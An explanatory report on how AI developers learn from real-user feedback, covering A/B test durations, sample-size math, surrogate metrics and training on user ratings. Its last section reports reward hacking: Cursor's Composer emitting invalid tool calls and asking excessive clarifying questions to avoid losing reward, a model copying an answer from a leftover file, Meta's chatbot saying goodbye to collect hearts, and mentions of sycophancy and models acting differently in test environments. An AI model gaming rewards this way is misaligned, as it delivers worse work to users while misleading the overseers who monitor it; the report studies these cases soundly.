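# Feedback from real users as a slow signal in AI development

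## What developers learn from real users, and why it takes calendar time

Deployment feedback is information about an AI model that comes only from real people using it. It includes the ratings they give, what they do after reading an answer, their complaints, and the incidents that follow a release. Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants collect it alongside their laboratory tests because much of what they want to know concerns users as well as the model. It usually arrives more slowly than a test score. A developer can test a new model on thousands of exam questions within hours, but has to wait until next month to see whether people are still using it then.

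### From training to release

A language model first learns from a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers and acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company trains the model on example answers written by people or by existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this step, the model writes answers to prompts, a *reward signal* scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Several reward signals operate at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

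The resulting candidate goes through *offline evaluations*, tests on a fixed set of prompts or tasks with no real users involved. OpenAI runs them on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and treats the results as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Experienced staff also talk to the candidate at length, and separate safety tests can block a launch. The company then runs a small *A/B test*, in which it randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares what the two groups do. If the results look good, it releases the model in stages to successively larger groups and monitors what happens. For one update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, OpenAI spent two days on the rollout and two more watching early usage before it began to withdraw the update in April 2025.

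Results from offline tests and from real use can differ even where a correct answer is easy to recognise. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on Visual Studio IntelliCode, a tool that suggests the next piece of code to a programmer. The right suggestion was among the tool's top five 90% of the time in offline evaluation, but 70% of the time in use. The gap is harder to close when the user's reaction is what developers want to measure. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which describes the software company Cursor's coding model, says that developers can reproduce the computer on which the model works far more easily than the person who directs it.

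### Ratings, behaviour and what they reveal

Users give feedback in two forms. An *explicit rating* is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a vote between two answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier work estimating that only 1–3% of users leave such ratings, and other work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

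*Implicit feedback* is a judgment that the developer infers from users' behaviour. Cursor checks whether a programmer keeps the model's edit and whether the next message expresses dissatisfaction. Meta recorded whether users of its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). Such signals require no extra effort from users and cover nearly all of them, but they are ambiguous. A second message may express interest, or it may be another attempt to get an answer the first reply didn't give. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) extracted users' reactions from two collections of chat logs and trained models on them. Training on the content of the reactions improved performance on short questions written by people, but not on longer and more complex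 ones.

Users' ratings and behaviour give developers information that offline tests supply poorly. The simplest kind is which answers and manners people prefer. A panel of employees can state its own preferences but cannot represent those of a large and varied public. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that no single default personality could suit them all.

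People do not always make a habit of using what they praised. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) lists daily, weekly and monthly return among the measures the company watches, on the reasoning that people come back to what is useful. The same post warns that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, so the amount of use is not a simple measure of success. Use can also have long-term effects on a person, for instance on mood, skills or friendships. The user may be unable to report such an effect at the time, and it may conflict with what the user enjoys.

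Real use also reveals rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million, and the product hosts 100,000 conversations a day. An offline test of 1,000 typical prompts has about a one in a thousand chance of triggering the failure. An A/B test on 1% of the traffic would take 1,000 days, on average, to produce one case, while full release would produce one about every ten days. With these assumed numbers, the failure would in practice first appear after full release, and even then someone would have to notice and report it.

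Abuse is also hard to sample because it comes from people looking for weaknesses. Developers hire testers to attack a model before release (red teaming), and OpenAI's launch-blocking safety tests focus on direct harm by malicious users. These measures cover the methods the testers think of, but outsiders with other motives and more time may find different ones after release.

### The delays in one feedback loop

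A *feedback loop* here means one full round, from the start of work on a new version to the decision about whether to keep it. Its length is a sum of six delays:

T = T(build) + T(expose) + T(outcome) + T(collect) + T(analyse) + T(decide)

T(build) is the time needed to produce a candidate that is ready for users, including its offline tests. T(expose) runs from that moment until the first user meets the candidate. T(outcome) is the wait between a user's encounter with the candidate and the event of interest, such as a return the next day. T(collect) runs from the first outcome until enough users have had theirs for a meaningful comparison, which depends on traffic and on how small a difference the developer hopes to detect. T(analyse) is the time spent reading the results, and T(decide) is the time spent choosing whether to release, revise or withdraw the candidate. Users normally join a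 test over a period of days, so some are still arriving after others have had their outcome. Starting T(collect) at the first outcome avoids counting that overlap twice.

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a loop in which AI does most of the research. Slingshot AI, which operates the mental-health support chatbot Ash, used a team of AI agents to improve the chatbot's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. In each cycle, the agents analysed recent conversations for patterns of failure and wrote revised prompts. Clinical experts reviewed these prompts, and the company then A/B tested one to three of them against the current one. A run of the agents took about 1.05 hours and cost $66 on average. The A/B test took about 48 hours because the main measure was whether a user came back the next day.

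Over eight cycles, the agents worked for about eight and a half hours and testing took 16 days, not counting the clinicians' time. If the agents had worked instantaneously, each cycle would have been about 2% shorter. The company could not have run the cycles in parallel, because each one started from users' conversations with the prompt then in service.

Ash is an extreme case because rewriting a prompt takes far less work than retraining a model. Meta retrained its character model and deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, or about one every five weeks. Each version went through a seven-day A/B test. Most of the remaining time presumably went into the steps that Nie and colleagues describe: selecting conversations, having annotators compare answers, training models to predict those comparisons, training the chat model and evaluating it offline. If those steps took no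 time, Meta could have deployed a new version every week, about five times as often. This is a rough upper estimate, because Meta also ran A/B tests on promising changes to its training methods, so it probably spent some of the other four weeks waiting for users too. The annotators, whose judgments provided the main reward signal, also work at human speed.

Faster AI researchers could therefore shorten T(build) and T(analyse), but how much this speeds up the whole loop depends on the share of it those two terms take up. The other delays depend on other factors. Good engineering shortens exposure. Cursor reports that it needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, and collect the data for the next training step. Caution lengthens exposure, since a staged release deliberately delays most users' access to the new version. A popular product collects cases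 sooner than an obscure one, whoever does the research. A company could let software make the decision, at least for minor changes, but OpenAI has committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch and to weighing qualitative impressions along with the numbers.

T(outcome) depends on how long the user's behavior takes to occur. Measuring whether users return the next day takes until the next day, and measuring a change over a month of use takes a month, however many researchers are working on it. More researchers can prepare more candidates for the same test period, so the developer learns about more ideas in that time, but the candidates have to share the available users. Meta typically gives each arm of a test 10% of its traffic, which leaves room for at most ten arms at a time if no user is in two of them.

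### How long outcomes take

The quickest outcomes come from programming. Ziegler and colleagues studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the file after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. For Composer, which makes larger edits, Jackson and colleagues say that feedback arrives within an hour of a suggestion, and Cursor can complete a whole training loop in about five hours. They expect feedback to slow down as models improve. An agent working alone on a long task may return to its user only every few hours, or less often, so users will make fewer judgments, though each will be about a finished piece of work.

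Effects on people can take weeks to appear, and early measurements can mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Over the four weeks, participants grew sadder about ending their conversations, and their psychosocial health did not discernibly benefit. A one-day test would have overstated the lasting appeal of the warmer versions almost threefold and missed the growing attachment.

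The date of measurement mattered less in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14, but not on day 1 or day 21, so a developer who looked only at the first or last day would have seen no difference. Because the trial measured several outcomes, chance may explain the temporary difference.

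The longer a study runs, the more other causes can affect its results. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. This problem is greater over a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Sustained social use was associated with lower wellbeing, but without random assignment the survey cannot establish which led to the other. The model can also change during that time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less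 than a year, so a result about a year of use would describe several versions of the model.

The table below shows how long an outcome typically takes, or how long a full test takes if the source gives only that. "Measured" means researchers recorded the outcome over that period, "reported" means a company states the figure without publishing the underlying data, and "illustrative" means the figure is based on assumed numbers.

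| Outcome | Typical delay | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted code suggestion still in the file | 30 seconds to 10 minutes | Ziegler and colleagues | Measured |
| Agent's edit kept or rejected | Within an hour | Jackson and colleagues | Reported |
| User returns the next day | About 48 hours for a full test | Zhu and colleagues | Measured |
| Engagement over a week | 7 days | Nie and colleagues | Measured |
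| First case of a one-in-a-million failure, at 100,000 conversations a day | 10 days on average | Worked example above | Illustrative |
| Change in attachment, loneliness or wellbeing | 4 weeks | Kirk and colleagues; Fang and colleagues | Measured |
| Wellbeing after sustained companion use | About 12 months | Zhang and colleagues | Measured (correlation only) |

Developers can shorten the wait by using an outcome from higher up the table as a stand-in for one further down, sometimes with little loss. Ziegler and colleagues compared Copilot's usage records with a survey of its users and found that the rate at which programmers accepted suggestions was a better predictor of how productive they felt than any measure of whether the code survived, though the correlation was modest (0.24) and concerned only perceived productivity. For Ash, the substitution is harder to assess. Zhu and colleagues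 acknowledge that the outcomes they ultimately care about mature too slowly to optimise against. They chose next-day return over changes in depression symptoms because software logs it automatically, without burdening users with surveys, and they point to evidence that people who engage more with Ash also improve more. But an association among existing users doesn't show whether a prompt that brings more people back the next day makes them any less depressed.

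## How long an A/B test has to run

An A/B test includes two of the six delays in a feedback loop, the wait for each user's outcome and the wait until enough users have had one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts on how online platforms run experiments. The participants said a test typically runs for between three days and three months. A social network may get the results it needs within a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book trips.

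### From a random split to a decision

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new chatbot model makes people more likely to return the next day. It randomly assigns each user to the old or new model and keeps them on it until the test ends. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. If the same person used both models on Monday, the company couldn't tell which one led them to return on Tuesday. When the outcome follows within seconds, a test can assign individual requests instead of users. GitHub, which trains a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, tests candidate models on a small percentage of requests.

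The company also has to choose its metric before the test starts, since with twenty metrics one will probably move by chance. Next-day return is one option. For Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues tracked breadth, the share of users who engage on an average day, and depth, how much those users engage. Depth alone could mislead, because a model that drives casual users away leaves only enthusiasts in the average. GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot's suggestions, but according to its *The road to better completions*, this can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many characters programmers accept and keep.

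The company next chooses the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest difference it wants to be able to find. By chance, the test may show a difference when the models are equally good, or miss a real one. The *significance level* caps the probability of the first error, usually at 5%. *Power* is the probability of detecting a difference as large as the minimum effect. Companies usually aim for 80%, which means the test misses one in five improvements of exactly that size.

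A decision rule then links results to actions, for example "launch if next-day return rises significantly and complaints do not". The rule can only use what the company measures. OpenAI's A/B test of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 looked good, although the update made the model flatter its users. Different rules can also lead to different decisions on the same results. GitHub's next-edit model of May 2025 showed 18.8% fewer suggestions than the model then in service, and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. The November model showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. If that rate is a share of the suggestions shown, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed with the May model but fell by 4 to 5% with the November model, so a rule that maximised accepted suggestions would have rejected the November model. GitHub regarded both models as improvements, since programmers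 also hid fewer suggestions.

A significant result can still be wrong, and how often that happens depends on the ideas that go into the tests. Kohavi (2022), a specialist in online experiments, has calculated the share of significant improvements that are false at companies with different success rates. If π is the proportion of tested ideas that really help, the false share is

0.025(1 − π) / (0.025(1 − π) + 0.8π)

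where 0.8 is the power and 0.025 is the chance that a useless idea looks significantly better (the other half of the 5% makes it look worse). At Microsoft, where a third of ideas work, 5.9% of apparent wins are false. For Airbnb's search, where 8% work, the figure is 26.4%.

Success rates may be low for language models too. GitHub tested nearly thirty next-edit models over the summer of 2025 and found none strong enough to replace the May release. If one candidate in thirty were a real improvement, almost half of all statistically significant wins would be false. Lowering the significance level to 1% would reduce that share to about 15%, but each test would need about 50% more users. A company whose AI agents produce many mediocre candidates could therefore need more user traffic.

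### How many users a test needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, at 5% significance and 80% power, a common rule gives the size of each group:

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of users per group, p is the rate at which the outcome occurs, and d is the minimum detectable effect, as an absolute difference between two rates. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which measures how much users differ from one another. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power. The factor of 2 accounts for the random noise in both groups. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many users.

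Suppose 20% of users return the next day and the company wants to detect a shift of half a percentage point. Then p is 0.2, d is 0.005, and n is 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.005², or about 102,000 users per group.

Detecting a change in a rare harm takes far more conversations. Suppose a harmful answer occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations with the old model and 2 of 100,000 with the new one. Then p, the average rate, is 0.000015 and d, the difference, is 0.00001, so each group needs about 2.4 million conversations. The test would compare about 24 harmful conversations with about 48. This assumes that someone recognises every harmful conversation and that the conversations are independent. If the harmful ones cluster among a few users, the test needs even more conversations.

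The table below shows how long two imaginary services would take to collect such samples. The small one enrolls 2,000 new people a day in its test and the large one enrolls 5 million, with one conversation each. ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users averaged at least 71 million a day, so a product of that size could enroll 5 million people a day from less than a tenth of its daily users.

| What the test should detect | Needed per group | Small service | Large service |
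|---|---|---|---|
| Return rate of 20% shifts by 2 points | 6,400 | 6 days | 4 minutes |
| Return rate of 20% shifts by 1 point | 25,600 | 26 days | 15 minutes |
| Return rate of 20% shifts by 0.5 points | 102,400 | 102 days | 1 hour |
| Return rate of 20% shifts by 0.1 points | 2.56 million | 7 years | 1 day |
| Harm doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations | 2.4 million | 6.6 years | 23 hours |

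The small service waits for its sample. The large one has its sample almost at once and waits for the outcome.

Some published tests of conversational products are very small. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group. If around 40% of users return the next day, a test of that size can reliably detect a shift of about 2.4 percentage points. The measured rise of 2.15 points was statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Small tests that reach significance also tend to overstate the effect, because only the larger estimates are statistically significant.

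An early stage of a gradual release can include too few users to show whether a change helps. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a customer-service assistant went to 1,346 users, with 1,328 in the comparison group. The share of problems that users solved without a human agent rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to +12. When the developers enlarged the test, the measured gain was smaller.

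Amounts such as minutes of use are often noisier than yes-or-no outcomes, because a few heavy users dominate the average. The rule then becomes n = 16c²/f², where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean and f is the relative change to detect. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) uses a relation of this form to explain why noisy metrics need large samples. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, detecting a 1% change takes 1.44 million users per group.

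Small developers also have to divide their users among many tests. GrowthBook, which sells experimentation software, reports that Khan Academy had completed 64 experiments on its AI tutor by February 2026, with 29 running and 13 queued. Automation reduces the work of running a test, but developers still have to wait for enough people to use the product. Users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex can create experiments on the company's Statsig platform, change the share of people who get a new version, and turn the results into a recommendation on whether to release it.

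### What more traffic cannot shorten

Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users, tested a new way of ordering its feed on 5% of its traffic, or about 20 million people a day. According to *SWIM* (2026), the test still ran for seven days, and one of its two main outcomes was retention over a week. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest test that ran for two months with about 12 million users in each group.

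One reason tests run this long is that usage changes over the week. A coding assistant may have mostly office workers as users from Monday to Thursday and more hobbyists on Saturday, and the two groups may want different things. A test that covers whole weeks averages over these differences. The 48-hour tests of the mental-health chatbot Ash give fair comparisons for the two days they cover, but the results may not hold for the rest of the week.

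Users also react to a change because it is new. This *novelty effect* fades as they get used to the new version. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest experiment in which notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. Effects can also grow over time, as people discover what a new model does well or stop trusting it. On the music service Pandora, a change in advertising could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months. The workshop participants agreed that novelty effects are common but not on how often they would change a decision. The gains lasted in one case, WeChat's search engine. *WeSearch* (2026) followed a one-week test with a one-month test, in which users still clicked on 0.68% more of the results. A larger sample measures the first week's effect more precisely, but it doesn't measure later effects.

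A test that measures whether users return after 30 days lasts 37 days if users join over a week, because the last to join need their 30 days too. Effects on habits also build up slowly. According to Sigerson and colleagues' participants, a change in how a social network ranks content takes about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows along a smooth exponential curve, about 15% of it appears within seven days, and detecting that 15% takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect. A very large service has enough users to do this and learn early that the change has an effect, but it has to wait to find out how big the effect will become.

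An ordinary A/B test also assumes that one user's version does not affect another user's behaviour. This assumption is doubtful when colleagues share code that an assistant wrote, or when students pass on a chatbot's answers. Such influence often makes the two groups more alike, which hides part of the effect however many users take part. Companies can assign whole teams or schools to a version instead, but people in the same team resemble each other, so each adds less information. With teams of 50 and a correlation of 0.02 between members, the test needs about twice as many users (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98). The influence also takes time to spread.

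### Methods that shorten a test

The simplest way to save testing time is to screen out weak candidates before they reach users. GitHub trains dozens of next-edit models a month, tries them in offline tests and with its own engineers, and A/B tests only the most promising. Such screening can discard a good model. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* gives the example of Qodo, whose offline coding tests showed no improvement with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, although the model had become much better at longer tasks.

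Other methods make the test itself more efficient. *CUPED*, short for "controlled experiments using pre-experiment data", removes differences between users that existed before the test. If someone used the chatbot heavily last month, their heavy use this week is weak evidence that the new model is good. CUPED therefore replaces each user's outcome Y with

Y − θ(X − X̄)

where X is the same user's earlier value, X̄ is the average of X, and θ is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X. This multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. On Microsoft's search engine Bing, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, cut the variance by about half, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. The same reduction would bring the 102,000 users in the first example down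 to 51,000. CUPED assumes that the new version cannot have affected X, which holds if the company records X before the test. It doesn't help with new users, who have no history, and it does little for rare harms that past behaviour barely predicts.

*Sequential tests* let a company stop once it has enough evidence. An ordinary test doesn't, because its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions are equal, is valid only if the company fixed the sample size in advance. A company that looks ten times and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will declare a winner between two identical versions nearly one time in five. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) defines p-values that allow continuous monitoring. If the versions are equal, the probability of ending with a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever rule the company uses to decide when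 to stop, and the same holds for any other threshold.

*A New Framework for Online Testing of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* (2020) describes one way to compute such values, the mixture sequential probability ratio test. After each new observation, the test calculates a ratio that measures how much better the data fit a weighted range of possible effects than no effect. The p-value is one divided by the highest ratio so far, so a ratio of 20 corresponds to 0.05. Large effects, including harmful ones, end the test early, but a test with a small effect may need more users than one of fixed length. The method also assumes that early users are a fair guide to later ones, but a company that stops after two days has seen only the days when novelty is strongest.

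*Interleaving*, a method from search engines, mixes the results of two ranking systems into one list and counts the user's clicks on each system's results. Because every user compares both systems, differences between users largely cancel out, and the company needs far fewer users. The method assumes that the product consists of separate items that the company can mix and credit to one system or the other. Essays from two models can't be mixed this way, so the nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to show two complete answers and ask which one the user prefers. This measures immediate preference, but not each model's effect on whether the user returns, because the user has seen both.

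A *bandit* algorithm moves traffic during the test towards the version that is doing better. Fewer users get a poor version, which is useful when a company is testing many variants of a prompt. Bandits work best when outcomes arrive quickly and the ranking of the versions doesn't change. If the outcome is whether users return after seven days, the algorithm acts on information at least a week old, and a version with a strong novelty effect may get most of the traffic before its appeal fades. The company also learns little about how much worse the losing versions are, because few people use them.

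### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

None of these methods shortens the wait for an outcome that takes six months to appear. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed the *surrogate index*, which replaces that outcome with a prediction. The company uses data on past users to fit a model that predicts the late outcome, say a subscription after six months, from early measures such as visits and messages in the first week. It then runs a one-week test, predicts the outcome for each user, and compares the two groups' average predictions.

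*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind using early measures to forecast a late outcome. Assignment in the short test must be random, at least among users with the same background. *Surrogacy* means that the early measures capture the new version's entire effect on the late outcome, so if we already know how a user's first week went, knowing which version they had would not improve the forecast. *Comparability* means that the past relation between early and late outcomes still holds in the new test.

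At Netflix, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 14 days of data to predict the average of the same measure over 63 days. Across 1,098 test arms, the predicted and actual averages led to the same launch decision about 95% of the time. The results imply that only about one arm in ten merited a launch, so a company that never launched anything would have made the same decision as the 63-day test about 90% of the time. Relying on the 14-day predictions would have caught 65% of the launches that the full 63 days supported. Of the launches based on those predictions, 79% were correct by the 63-day standard, and none proved significantly harmful. A company could run up to four times as many short tests, and the researchers calculate that running about 53% more would make up for the missed improvements. The 63-day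 average includes the 14 days used to predict it, which makes agreement more likely.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. The choice of early measure mattered, because targeting customers directly by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

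Comparability is much less plausible when the product itself changes, as it does with a new model. Suppose that people who sent an old chatbot many messages in their first week tended to keep their subscriptions because they found it useful. If a new model ends every reply with a question, people will send more messages for a different reason, and the index will overestimate how many of them stay subscribed. If an agent finishes in one step what used to take ten messages, the index will wrongly predict that its satisfied users are about to leave. Sigerson and colleagues' participants said that the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the long-term metric, can perform poorly for new products and radical changes, among other cases. They also generally trusted surrogates only among experiments of the same class. One described how a company could break a surrogate by noticing that activity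 on day 7 goes with activity on day 60 and then sending everyone a notification every seven days.

Early metrics can also fail as surrogates for long-term outcomes. A model might weaken users' skills or their trust in it without any visible change in the first week, and a permanent change keeps affecting people after the test ends. Differences between users can also make early metrics misleading. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that makes loyal users much more active and users close to leaving slightly less active, so total early activity rises while long-term retention falls. The workshop participants considered such reversals rare on established platforms.

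A company can check a surrogate only by running at least some tests for the full period. For a six-month outcome, the first check takes six months, and by then the company may already have replaced the model it tested.

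## Training directly on user ratings and behaviour

An A/B test uses people's reactions to choose between finished models. Developers can also train a model on those reactions, so that it gives more of the answers that people liked or used. The reactions are then a training target as well as a measurement, and a model can sometimes get better reactions without giving better answers.

### From a reaction to a reward

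The product first logs each reaction together with the conversation that led to it. The developer then has to turn the reaction into a number. This is simplest for code completion, where a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives an example for Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

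0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so training for the highest average reward also teaches the model when to show nothing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers worked as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

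Written complaints need an extra step because the developer first has to identify them. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to sort users' messages into praise, complaints and neither. On 109 hand-labelled conversations, it was right 55% of the time. Newer models may do better, but any sorting mistakes carry over into the reward. The researchers also found that training a model towards answers that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints could make the model worse.

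A third option is to train a separate *reward model* that predicts how users will react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its Meta AI chatbot, where users add a heart to about 0.1% of messages. Meta collected a million answers, raised the share with hearts in the dataset to 10% so that the reward model had enough examples, and trained it to estimate the probability that an answer would receive one. The reward model could then score the chatbot's new answers immediately. Meta needed users to supply the original hearts and test the finished chatbot, but not during the chatbot's training, which took one to two days on 256 high-end chips.

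Developers usually combine users' reactions with other rewards, because people may like an answer that is wrong or unsafe. Meta added two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which it had trained on paid annotators' judgments. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from the original model.

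Before release, the developer runs regression tests to check that the update hasn't broken anything that used to work. The new version then goes to users, whose reactions can be used in the next round. This method is also available outside large companies. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version for code completion, with a final A/B test before release.

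### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor had extended the approach from Tab to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, which have two problems that training on real use avoids. Users are harder to simulate than computers. Models also sometimes recognise a fake environment and behave differently in it, Federico Cassano of Cursor said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

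Each cycle of what Cursor calls *real-time reinforcement learning* starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version of the model. Software in the editor records what users do, and Cursor's systems convert these records into rewards. Cursor then uses the rewards to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It runs the new version, or checkpoint, through a set of tests that includes CursorBench, its own collection of programming tasks, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

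Cursor works at this speed because the method needs *on-policy* data, meaning data from the same version of the model that the developer is about to update. The reason lies in a formula that Jain gives for Tab:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)]

J is the average reward, s is the situation (the state of the programmer's code), and a is what the model does in it. π(a | s) is the probability that the model does a in situation s, and R is the resulting reward. ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights, and E for an average over many cases. In effect, training makes each action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative.

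The formula holds only if the average covers actions of the current model. After an update, the logged actions come from the previous model. For example, an update might stop a model from rewriting files that nobody asked it to touch. Further training on the old records would keep penalising those rewrites, and the model might start to avoid edits that users want. Jackson and colleagues cite this risk as one reason for using fresh data. Fresh data is still noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

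Older interactions are still useful for other kinds of training. In July 2026, Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including users' interactions with code and software tools.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before an answer, fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The improvements may not be independent, since users may complain less simply because the model responds faster.

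Cursor can run the five-hour cycle because it rewards outcomes that appear quickly. The short cycle doesn't provide earlier information about slow outcomes, such as whether an edit makes the software harder to maintain.

### Higher rewards without better answers

Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour that is rewarded by mistake. Jackson and colleagues report two cases of *reward hacking*, in which Composer earned a higher reward without doing better work.

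The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. On a task Composer was likely to fail, a normal attempt could bring a negative reward, while an invalid call removed the example from the training data. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on such tasks. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

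The second case was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. These are useful when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The share of interactions with an edit would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

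Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes such cheating on a simulated task, in which the model was supposed to rebuild a deleted feature and instead recovered part of the answer from a leftover file. But users can object only to failures they notice, and a programmer who gets one unnecessary question may not see it as a failure. Cursor discovered the excess of questions by monitoring edits.

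Meta's experiment shows how the problem grows as user feedback gains weight. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot, changing only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Rate of hearts from users | Score from helpfulness reward model | Answers containing "bye" |
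|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 0.1% | (reference) | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The larger gain is clear, but the smaller one is less certain than its reported p-value of 0.034 suggests. Meta assigned users to versions but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent, although one user may give many hearts. If this clustering increased the variance by only 17%, the p-value would rise above 0.05.

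The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end the conversation. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. In one example the moderate version answered a greeting with a farewell, and in another the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Safety scores fell slightly in both versions. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the answer also scores well for helpfulness.

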